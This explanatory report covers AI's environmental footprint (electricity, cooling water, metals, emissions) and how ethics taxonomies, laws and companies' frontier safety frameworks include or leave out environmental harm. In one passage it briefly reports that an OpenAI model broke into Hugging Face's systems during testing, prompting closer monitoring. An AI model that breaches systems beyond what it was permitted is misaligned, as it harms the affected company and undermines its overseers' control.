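# The environmental costs of AI and their place in AI risk frameworks

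## What are AI's environmental costs, and what kinds of risk framework might cover them?

The artificial intelligence (AI) models behind chatbots, image generators and coding assistants run on specialised chips in data centres, which hold thousands of servers. AI's environmental costs are the electricity, water, metals and land used to build and run these data centres and their equipment, and the greenhouse gases, air and water pollution and discarded electronics that result. Data centres of every kind, including those that do no AI work, used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026).

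Researchers, standards bodies, companies and governments have written many documents on the risks of AI. Some list environmental costs alongside bias and loss of privacy. Others, focused on AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control, leave them out. That omission may be an oversight or a sensible division of labour, depending on what the costs are and what each document is for.

### One server, from mine to scrap

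An AI server is a computer in which an ordinary processor feeds data to a handful of accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models very fast. Most people know accelerators as graphics cards or GPUs. Google designs its own kind, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

The environmental costs of an AI server begin with mining the metals used to make it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German computing society, lists the materials in a standard server, which weighs about 16 kg. Most of that is iron and its alloys, with 1.4 kg of aluminium, 1 kg of copper and small amounts of tin, gold and tantalum. An AI server needs more copper and aluminium because it draws more current and gives off more heat. Strip mining for bauxite, the ore of aluminium, destroys tropical habitat, copper mines leak acidic water,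 and small-scale gold mining releases mercury.

Chipmakers then turn silicon wafers into processors and memory. Processing the wafer alone takes more than a thousand steps and about 300 chemicals. Chip factories use a lot of electricity and rinse the wafers with ultra-pure water. They etch circuits with fluorinated gases, which warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Their wastewater can also contain PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that do not break down.

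The server also needs a building, whose construction emits carbon and takes up land. The largest sites cover several square kilometres. Spread over the decades that a data centre stands, the construction emissions are small, at under 5% of the lifetime total for the Google hardware studied in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025). But a site that seals the soil or clears a habitat does so from the first day, however long the building lasts.

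Once installed, the server may first help to train a model. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well, which occupies large clusters of chips for long stretches. In everyday use, which engineers call inference, the trained model answers questions, draws pictures or works through tasks. One answer takes little energy, but people ask for billions of them, and Lea Reitmeier and Sylvan Lutz of the London School of Economics (LSE) put inference at 80–90% of AI computing. Training and inference both use electricity and cooling water. The pollution depends on which power plants supply the electricity. Those plants are usually far away, but some companies now burn gas on site. Reitmeier and Lutz cite an estimate of 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which would make it one of the area's largest sources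 of these gases, which harm both health and ecosystems.

Operators retire a server after perhaps six years. Some parts go to a second user and others to recyclers, but operators also shred working equipment so that no one can recover the data on it. Schön and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the world's electronic waste is formally collected and recycled. The rest can leach toxic substances, and its metals are lost.

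Analysts divide these stages into operational impacts, which come from running the hardware for training or use, and embodied impacts, which come from making, housing and disposing of it. Schneider and colleagues, who work at Google, measured both for five generations of TPU. Their per-chip results for the 2024 model, multiplied by the eight chips in a server, give about 5.5 tonnes of embodied emissions, in carbon dioxide equivalent. Six years of operation add about 46 tonnes based on the average mix of the grids that supplied the electricity, or about 17 tonnes after crediting Google's purchases of clean power. Embodied emissions are therefore about a tenth of the total without that credit and a quarter with it.

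Such figures come from life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's impacts from raw material to disposal within a stated boundary. A "cradle-to-gate" study stops when the product leaves the factory, while a "cradle-to-grave" study continues through disposal. In principle, the method covers much more than carbon. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) lists metal depletion, water consumption and toxicity to people and other living things as important impacts of computing hardware. Its estimates for graphics cards cover only carbon and metals, because there are no good, recent open data on water and toxicity. Data on disposal are also missing. The best-known figures on AI's environmental costs therefore cover electricity and carbon partly because people can measure them.

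The effects described so far make up AI's direct footprint, which is the resources used and pollution caused by its own hardware and buildings. AI also has indirect effects, which come from what people do with it. Oil and gas companies use it to find new reserves and cut the cost of extraction, and cheaper fuel may lead people to burn more of it. But the International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, if barriers to wider uptake come down. Efficiency also has an indirect effect, which economists call the rebound effect. When a task gets cheaper, people do more of it, and the extra use offsets some or all of the saving. Morand and colleagues see a pattern consistent with this in graphics cards, whose computing efficiency rose exponentially over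 about a decade while the power each card draws rose slightly.

### Watts, watt-hours and litres

News reports often mix up power and energy. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment. Energy, in watt-hours, is the amount it has used over time. The Google server above draws 2,173 watts on average, so it uses about 19,000 kilowatt-hours if left on for a year. Power matters to grid operators because generators and cables must cope with the peak, while the fuel burned and carbon emitted depend on the energy used.

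A data centre also uses electricity for things other than computing. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* lists cooling, backup supplies and lighting alongside servers, storage and network equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing the site's total energy use by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours on everything else for every kilowatt-hour of computing.

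Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and removing that heat uses most of the on-site water. In a common design, air or liquid carries heat from the chips to a loop of chilled water. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat to a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower outside. There the water falls as a spray through a stream of air, and some of it evaporates, carrying the heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator must regularly drain some of it and top up the tower with fresh water.

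Water withdrawal is the water taken from a river, lake or aquifer, and consumption is the part of it that does not come back, mostly because it has evaporated. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a cooling tower with good water consumes about 80% of what it withdraws. Power plants consume a much smaller share, since many of them pass river water through once and return it warm. The paper puts the American average at about 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed for each kilowatt-hour generated.

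Their estimate for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, combines the energy used in training with the water and energy efficiency of data centres. Training took about 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours. Microsoft's American data centres used an average of 0.55 litres of water on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, a measure called water usage effectiveness (WUE), and had an average PUE of 1.17.

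- Water consumed on site: 1,287,000 × 0.55, or about 0.7 million litres.
- Water consumed at power plants: 1,287,000 × 1.17 × 3.14, or about 4.7 million litres.

The power-plant figure rises to about 66 million litres if it counts the 43.8 litres of water withdrawn per kilowatt-hour instead of the 3.14 litres consumed. A headline could describe any of the three estimates as "the water used to train GPT-3", though none of them includes the water used to make the chips.

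Operators can avoid cooling towers by using dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator, and evaporate no water. Dry coolers have usually needed more electricity, which moves some of the water use to the power plant. That trade-off may be easing, since Masanet notes that new AI hardware can run on much warmer coolant, which dry coolers can handle efficiently in many climates. Masanet also warns that "closed-loop cooling" doesn't necessarily mean "no water". A sealed loop can cool the servers inside a building while a tower outside evaporates water all summer.

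### Hazard, harm, likelihood, severity

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety arguments for advanced AI, includes both environmental and physical harm among the harms a hazard can cause.

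For a data centre with cooling towers in a river basin that runs low in summer, the hazard is its demand for water on hot days. The harm might be dry wells, failed crops or a dead stream. Likelihood is the chance that a drought and peak demand coincide, and severity depends on how many people and how much wildlife suffer, how long they suffer, and whether the damage can be undone.

Carbon emissions fit less neatly, because a data centre on a gas-fired grid is certain to cause them. They can still count as a risk under the usual definitions, since a probability of 100% is still a probability. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, proposes to call a risk "known" when the harm has already happened or is certain to happen. It defines harm as an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, whereas *Risk Sources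 and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), also on the EU law, defines it as damage or loss to people, property and the environment. Under the 2022 paper's narrower definition, a polluted river counts as harm only once it makes somebody ill or infringes someone's rights.

A framework's treatment of environmental costs also depends on its scoring rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that rates each hazard from 1 to 64 based on its likelihood, its severity, and how easily people can detect or control it. Frequent, permanent hazards score high, while hazards that build up gradually and are easy to detect score low. Greenhouse gas emissions are frequent, permanent, gradual, and easy to detect, so it is hard to guess how they would score.

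### Five kinds of document

An ethics taxonomy classifies the harms that AI does to people and society now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental damage. Academic and policy researchers write most of these taxonomies, for developers, auditors and officials who need a checklist. A taxonomy helps with an early decision about which harms to look for. A long list has few drawbacks at that stage, and nobody has to rank the harms by importance.

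General risk management standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They are for any organisation that builds or uses AI, from banks to hospitals. A standard describes a continuing process for finding, ranking and dealing with risks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes this process from one of its components, risk assessment, which is a systematic study of what could go wrong with a particular system. A standard can therefore mention the environment without anybody assessing a system's environmental effects. ISO's general guideline on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, without using the word harm, so what counts as a risk depends largely on an organisation's own objectives.

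AI developers write their own frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. A company typically uses its framework to name a few dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and to state what it will do if a model reaches them. The company also uses the framework to guide its staff and to tell governments and the public what to expect. The framework helps the company decide whether to continue developing a particular model or release it, and with what safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

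That report is the leading example of a scientific assessment of AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report is written for policymakers but makes no specific recommendations. It aims to establish what the evidence supports, so that governments can decide where to act and where to wait.

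Laws differ from all of these because companies have to obey them. The EU's AI Act, the best-known law specifically on AI, contains a category of "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Other writers use the phrase differently. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of AI's spread through society, and Schön and colleagues for environmental harm that works through AI's place in the economy. Laws about energy, water or buildings may also contain rules that affect AI's environmental costs. Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data centre water use that US lawmakers and officials have introduced since January 2025.

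Environmental costs are a standard entry in some of these documents and absent from others, even within a single series. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covered them. The second, a year later, does not, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This also excluded bias, privacy and copyright. The second report's definition of risk, the probability and severity of a harm, would still allow it to cover environmental harm, and data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at sites that specialise in AI, according to the IEA. Bengio and colleagues present the narrower scope as a division of labour with other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, but this works only if others do cover the omitted topics.

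## Which AI risk taxonomies and policies list environmental harm?

Roughly two in five published AI risk taxonomies list environmental harm as a separate risk. Laws and official policies on AI cover it less than almost any other kind of risk, at least in the United States, which produced most of the documents researchers have counted. Some headline figures for coverage are much higher, but they group the environment with jobs, inequality or "well-being". The division of labour that Bengio and colleagues describe is therefore only partly in place.

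### From training emissions to a standard heading

The environmental harm category began with carbon emissions. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum measured the power that processors drew while training language models. They multiplied it by the training time, added the data centre's overhead and converted the total to emissions using the US average per unit of electricity. Their most famous estimate, for an automated search for a better model design, roughly equalled the lifetime emissions of five cars. Researchers at Google later put the figure 88 times lower, but the comparison had already made training emissions a public issue. The estimates left out water, chip manufacturing and the everyday use of finished models.

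Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues built an ethical argument on this work in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They asked whether it is fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan, who face rising seas and floods, to suffer the climate harm from ever-larger English-language models that do little for them. This argument treats emissions, much like bias, as a question of who benefits and who is harmed, which made them a natural entry in an ethics taxonomy. The paper's environmental discussion still dealt mainly with energy and carbon.

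*Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, lists 21 risks in six groups. The last group combines environmental harm with automation and unequal access to AI. The environmental entry covers energy, emissions, fresh water for cooling and the metals in hardware, as well as indirect effects. The team kept environmental harm in a revised taxonomy in 2022. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, describes DeepMind's taxonomy as one of the most widely used, with "socioeconomic and environmental harms" as one of its six groups.

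In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), Irene Solaiman and colleagues listed "environmental costs and carbon emissions" as one of seven things to evaluate in a model, separate from its financial costs. They also noted that researchers had not agreed on what a full footprint should include, though a leading list of AI risks had included water and minerals since 2021.

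### What the early ethics guidelines covered

While researchers were writing taxonomies, governments, companies and professional bodies were publishing principles for ethical AI, most of which did not mention sustainability. For *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 such documents and sorted their contents by hand into 11 themes. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists their counts, with transparency in 87% of the documents, fairness in 81%, privacy in 56% and sustainability in 17%, or about 14 documents. Only dignity and solidarity appeared in fewer. The three reviewers suggested that sustainability was "flying under the radar" of the mainstream debate, which is partly because the 84 documents predate Strubell's estimates.

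*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) reviewed 22 guidelines, 73% of which covered "common good, sustainability, well-being", according to the *State of AI Ethics Report*. That figure can't show how many dealt with AI's environmental costs, because a company's guidelines could fall into this category by promising that AI will benefit humanity, without mentioning electricity use. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of national approaches, cites Hagendorff in discussing how far such documents make AI's "hidden costs" visible, including energy and raw materials. It credits the European Union's expert group on AI with acknowledging them.

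In November 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, published a recommendation on AI ethics that includes sustainability among its ten principles. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that 193 states have adopted it. This principle can cover both using AI to help the environment and limiting the damage that AI does to it.

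### Why 73% of frameworks became 38%

The largest count of AI risk lists comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) searched research databases and reference lists, asked experts for suggestions and kept 74 documents that each propose a general classification of AI risks. They excluded work on a single kind of risk or a single industry, so a paper solely about AI's carbon emissions isn't included.

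The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from each document, which gave 1,725 entries. They then labelled the entries by cause and by type of harm. The cause labels record whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after release. The type labels cover seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The team could assign a type to 1,506 entries, since the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

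MIT's seven domains extend DeepMind's groups, which is why environmental harm (subdomain 6.6) shares a domain with five social and economic risks. MIT's short definition lists the energy use of data centres and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware, but omits water, which Weidinger and colleagues had included.

PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the data, shows how the coders labelled one entry on the energy use and emissions of general-purpose AI. They recorded the cause as an AI system and the harm as unintentional. Neither label fits well, because people decide to build and power data centres and know beforehand that the servers will use electricity. But the coders' rule was to follow each source's presentation of a risk without interpreting it, so the labels may have come from the source's wording.

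The first version of the Repository, released in 2024, covered 43 frameworks. Press reports, such as FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance*, said that 73% of them included "socioeconomic and environmental harms". A framework counts towards this figure if it includes any of the category's six subdomains, so one that mentions job losses but not the environment still counts. The April 2025 version of the team's preprint, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), *The AI Risk Repository*, gives separate figures for each subdomain, based on 65 frameworks and 1,612 risks.

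| Subdomain | Share of frameworks | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 3% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 35% | 2% |
| Governance failure | 30% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Whole domain | 76% | 19% |

About 25 of the 65 frameworks list environmental harm, only half of those counted in the 76%. It ranks tenth among the 24 subdomains, far behind discrimination (63%) and breaches of privacy (59%) but ahead of exposure to toxic content (33%). It accounts for 4% of the individual risks, almost exactly the share each subdomain would have if the risks were spread evenly.

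The version with 74 frameworks adds nine to those 65. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) notes that one of the nine, Chin's 2025 paper on catastrophic AI risks, includes environmental risk. If the team did not relabel the older documents, the share of frameworks that include environmental risk must be between about 34% and 46%, whatever the other eight contain.

Slattery and colleagues hope that their review will discourage duplication, such as new taxonomies that include "socioeconomic and environmental harm". This advice makes more sense for the domain as a whole, which 76% of existing frameworks cover, than for each of its parts. An author who followed it might leave out the environment as already well covered, although only 38% of frameworks mention it.

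These counts also do not measure how serious people think a risk is, because the database records neither likelihood nor severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the surveyed experts judged that five of 24 risks, including environmental harm, had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic mitigations. The counting has some weaknesses too, since the team did not have two people extract and label every entry independently and has not tested whether outsiders would apply the labels in the same way.

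### Developers rarely list it

People who release AI models write about environmental harm much less often than researchers do. Rao and colleagues examined about 460,000 model cards, the pages that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template's instructions in place. Environmental harm made up at most 0.3% of the 37,401 mentions of risk in the remaining cards, compared with 3% of the risks from researchers in the 2024 version of MIT's database.

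The real gap is probably smaller, because Rao and colleagues looked for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethics, misuse and safety. Hugging Face's standard template puts environmental impact in a separate section, where developers can report hardware, hours of use and emissions. The count would miss a developer who filled in only that section. The result still suggests that when developers think about what could go wrong with a model, they think of wrong or biased answers, which they can see in its output.

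The AI Incident Database, a collection of press reports about AI failures, has a similar slant. The whole socioeconomic and environmental domain accounts for 4% of its cases, against 18% of the risks that researchers list. Rao and colleagues suggest that slow harms are harder to trace to a cause and less likely to make the news. A data centre's emissions add a little to a global total, whereas a chatbot's bad advice affects a particular person on a particular day.

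### A close match, but in few frameworks

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from a company that audits AI systems, gives a more optimistic account. It lists environmental impact as one of eight public categories, covering energy, carbon, resource use and electronic waste. The paper compares each category with 18 laws, standards and risk lists, and grades how well the contents match. It describes environmental impact as the "cleanest cross-framework convergence" in the taxonomy, and says that environmental concerns were absent from early taxonomies but now have broad consensus.

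Their own comparison finds a match in only four of the 18:

- the Generative AI Profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)
- the MIT Repository
- IBM's AI Risk Atlas

All four matches are close, which is presumably what "cleanest" refers to. Other categories have both close and loose matches. But four is the fewest close matches of any of the eight categories. Bias, privacy and security each have ten or more. Even agentic AI (systems that plan and act with little supervision) has five, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe its coverage as a "governance gap".

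"Broad consensus" is hard to defend on this evidence, particularly because the four sources are not equally strong. The MIT Repository compiles other people's lists, most of which leave out the environment. The OECD principle combines sustainability with inclusive growth, so it has the same problem as the 73% figures.

None of the four is binding law, either. Eticas found no match in any of the seven documents that it groups under compliance, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, so the lack of a match doesn't mean that a law has nothing on the subject. But an auditor who works only from the risks in those seven documents would have little reason to look at environmental costs.

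Eticas's audit method turns risks into tests, measurements and grades in five core areas: bias, privacy, reliability, security and governance. Environmental impact is not among them, although Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that life cycle analysis would suit the whole category.

### A thousand policies, read by a language model

MIT's researchers have also studied AI laws and policies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). As of March 2026, environmental harm was one of the five least-covered subdomains in this collection, along with AI welfare, risks from interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human effort and the centralisation of power. Security weaknesses, privacy and lack of transparency were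 among the best covered.

This ranking is compatible with Eticas's finding because the two projects measured different things. Eticas measured how closely a framework's wording matched its own category, while MIT counted the documents that covered each subdomain. A few frameworks can describe environmental harm in nearly the same terms even if hundreds of laws never mention it.

The documents also have different purposes. A taxonomy can list many risks, but a legislator drafting a bill on deepfakes or hiring software is addressing one problem and has no reason to mention the water used to cool data centers. One would therefore expect few such bills to cover environmental harm, even if lawmakers care about the environment.

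AGORA may not include some of the relevant law, because it collects documents that directly and substantively address AI technology. A state law on how much water a data centre may draw could easily fall outside that scope, since it would apply whatever the computers were used for. Masanet's count of more than 120 American policies on data centre water gives an idea of how much the ranking could leave out. The ranking is better evidence about laws on AI than about how the law treats AI's environmental costs.

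The archive is also weighted toward the United States. *Introducing AGORA*, the paper that presented it, reports that it was especially thorough on US federal law at its launch in 2024, and most of the documents in MIT's analysis are still American. Many are proposals that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating the pattern as representative of the world.

The researchers used a language model to classify the documents because reading about a thousand of them against 24 subdomains would be difficult for any team. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot version of the project. The researchers compared five models with six human reviewers and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then classified more than 950 documents. According to CSET's summary of the pilot, the comparison used only six documents. A sample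 that small can expose gross errors, but it can't establish how often a model misjudges a rarely covered subdomain, which may hardly appear in the sample.

For the 2026 update, the researchers replaced a five-point scale with three levels (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) and changed the instructions to make the model less overconfident, according to the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven. The model still tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document only contains the language of governance. According to an earlier page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model had misinterpreted "governance failure" so badly that that category's high rank was unusable. A systematic validation is still under way.

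Rao and colleagues partly tested this kind of labeling. They had a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, label the risks in MIT's Repository, and its labels matched those of the human coders 83% of the time. But the test used only the seven broad domains, one of which includes both environmental harm and inequality, so a model could confuse the two and still match the human coders.

These errors probably don't explain why environmental harm ranks so low. A model that overestimates coverage would tend to raise scores, and words such as "emissions" and "electricity" are easier to recognise than an abstract idea like governance failure. Environmental harm's exact rank among the bottom five is much less certain. A policy can also mention the environment without aiming to protect it. For example, an order that speeds up environmental permits for new data centres discusses the environment at length,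 but its purpose is to get the data centres built sooner.

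## Why do frontier safety frameworks leave environmental costs out?

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and none of the frameworks lists environmental harm among the risks it covers. The main reason is that these frameworks deal with dangerous capabilities, while a data centre's emissions depend on how many chips it runs and where its electricity comes from, regardless of what its models can do. The frameworks' focus on severe harm explains the omission less than one might expect, because companies have also left the environment out of documents that cover much less severe harms.

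### The risks that developers cover

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve. Three companies have since replaced theirs: Anthropic (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) and Meta (*Advanced AI Scaling Framework*). Google DeepMind's update merged two earlier categories, misalignment and machine-learning research, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The table reflects these changes. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

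| Developer | Main risks covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and AI research |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
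| Amazon | CBRN; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyberattacks; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | CBRN; cyberattacks; manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |
| G42 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks |
| Magic | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; autonomous replication |
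| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |

Frontier safety frameworks focus mainly on weapons and cyberattacks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees a consensus emerging around both. Cohere and NVIDIA also cover unlawful discrimination, a standard entry in ethics taxonomies. Companies can therefore include everyday social harms in their frameworks, but neither of these two has included environmental costs.

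Anthropic's policy does mention energy, but as a field of research. Anthropic is concerned that AI could automate work on energy, robotics or weapons so fast that it upsets the global balance of power.

Companies tend to address their electricity and water use outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But a usage policy sets rules for customers, so it would not limit Anthropic's own resource use. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June has separate headings for safety and for "AI infrastructure and energy".

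### How companies look for risks

Developers find risks mostly through threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security that the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes. Analysts imagine an attacker, such as a terrorist group, and work out how it could use a model to cause extreme harm. They then look for the steps at which the model would help most. For loss-of-control risks, they treat the model itself as the attacker. A data centre's heavy water use involves no attacker, so a company could apply this method carefully and still miss it.

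Once a company has identified a dangerous capability, it sets a threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and protecting it from theft. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

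None of these safeguards would save water, and some use extra electricity. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced closer monitoring of its strongest models, after one of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored. The monitoring may well be worth the extra electricity, but the company's criteria for choosing risks give it no reason to count that electricity as a drawback.

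Capability thresholds would also be a poor tool for limiting emissions. The same model causes far more emissions when it runs on gas power than on hydroelectric power, but it performs the same on capability tests. A developer could limit emissions or water use directly, but that limit would not be a capability threshold.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published unusually explicit rules for choosing which risks to track. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Two environmental harms illustrate how these rules work: the greenhouse gas emissions from powering data centres, and the depletion of an aquifer (an underground layer of rock or sand that holds water) by a data centre that uses its water for cooling.

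To count as **plausible**, a risk must have a causal pathway to severe harm, "enabled by frontier AI". The pathway for emissions is well understood. Power plants burn fuel, and the carbon dioxide warms the climate, which leads to heat, floods and crop failures. For the aquifer, pumping lowers the water table until wells run dry and farms or towns lose their supply. Both harms meet the criterion if "enabled by frontier AI" includes the computing that AI needs. But OpenAI also requires the pathway to lie within a "capability area", which suggests that the harm has to come from something the model can do. Neither harm meets the criterion on that reading.

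Emissions and water use fail OpenAI's "measurable" criterion because of its wording, which requires a test of the model's capabilities whose results closely track the potential for harm. No such test exists for either, since a model's score doesn't show how its servers were powered or cooled. Yet both are easier to measure than the risks that meet the criterion, because electricity and water meters are far more precise than any test of whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

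OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year from gas plants emitting 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would be responsible for about 3.5 million tonnes a year. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190, so the damage would be roughly $670 million a year. Thirty such data centres would take ten years to cause $200 billion in damage. The industry as a whole could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold, but a single model almost certainly wouldn't, and OpenAI assesses risk model by model. A depleted aquifer could ruin a farming region, but one data centre's share of the pumping seems unlikely to cause damage on this scale.

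The **net new** criterion excludes both harms most clearly. It covers only outcomes that nobody could bring about with the tools available in about 2021, without frontier AI. Power stations were warming the climate and farmers were draining aquifers long before then. OpenAI also counts an old kind of harm as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale. AI has made computing use more electricity, but steelmaking and cement production each emit far more than data centres do, so the scale isn't new either.

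**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Neither emissions nor aquifer depletion is an instantaneous harm. There is a good case that emissions are irremediable, because some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for many centuries and nobody can yet remove it cheaply in large amounts, but people can prevent some of the resulting harm with flood defences or cooling. Whether aquifer depletion is irremediable depends on the geology. Rain refills a shallow aquifer in a few wet years, while ancient groundwater under a desert hardly refills at all, and overpumped clay layers can compact and permanently lose room for water. Even when an aquifer doesn't recover, a town can often pay to pipe in water from elsewhere.

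Emissions might therefore meet the severity and permanence criteria, while the aquifer would probably fail on severity as well. Neither meets the "net new" criterion, and neither involves a capability that OpenAI could measure.

These rules have affected other risks too. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion altogether, saying that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", an argument that could also apply to emissions.

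The criteria can't be the original reason for the omission, though, because OpenAI added them only in April 2025 (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The first version, from December 2023, covered cyberattacks, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and also left out the environment. OpenAI designed its framework around dangerous capabilities from the start and later added criteria that fit that design. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company now says the framework no longer suits the systems it is building. Its stated reasons for the rewrite are monitoring, alignment and security, so there is little sign that it will add the environment.

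A change in Anthropic's safety policy could, in principle, make more room for emissions. The earlier policy aimed to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In the 2026 version, Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers, which one careful company cannot control. Emissions work the same way, since each company adds a little to the total that does the damage. Anthropic also defines catastrophic risk loosely, with "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as one example, and severe climate change would surely qualify. It is much harder to argue that AI's own share of climate change would, and Anthropic hasn't applied its reasoning to AI's emissions.

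### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Two laws now define which large risks developers must manage, so developers no longer choose all their own categories. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

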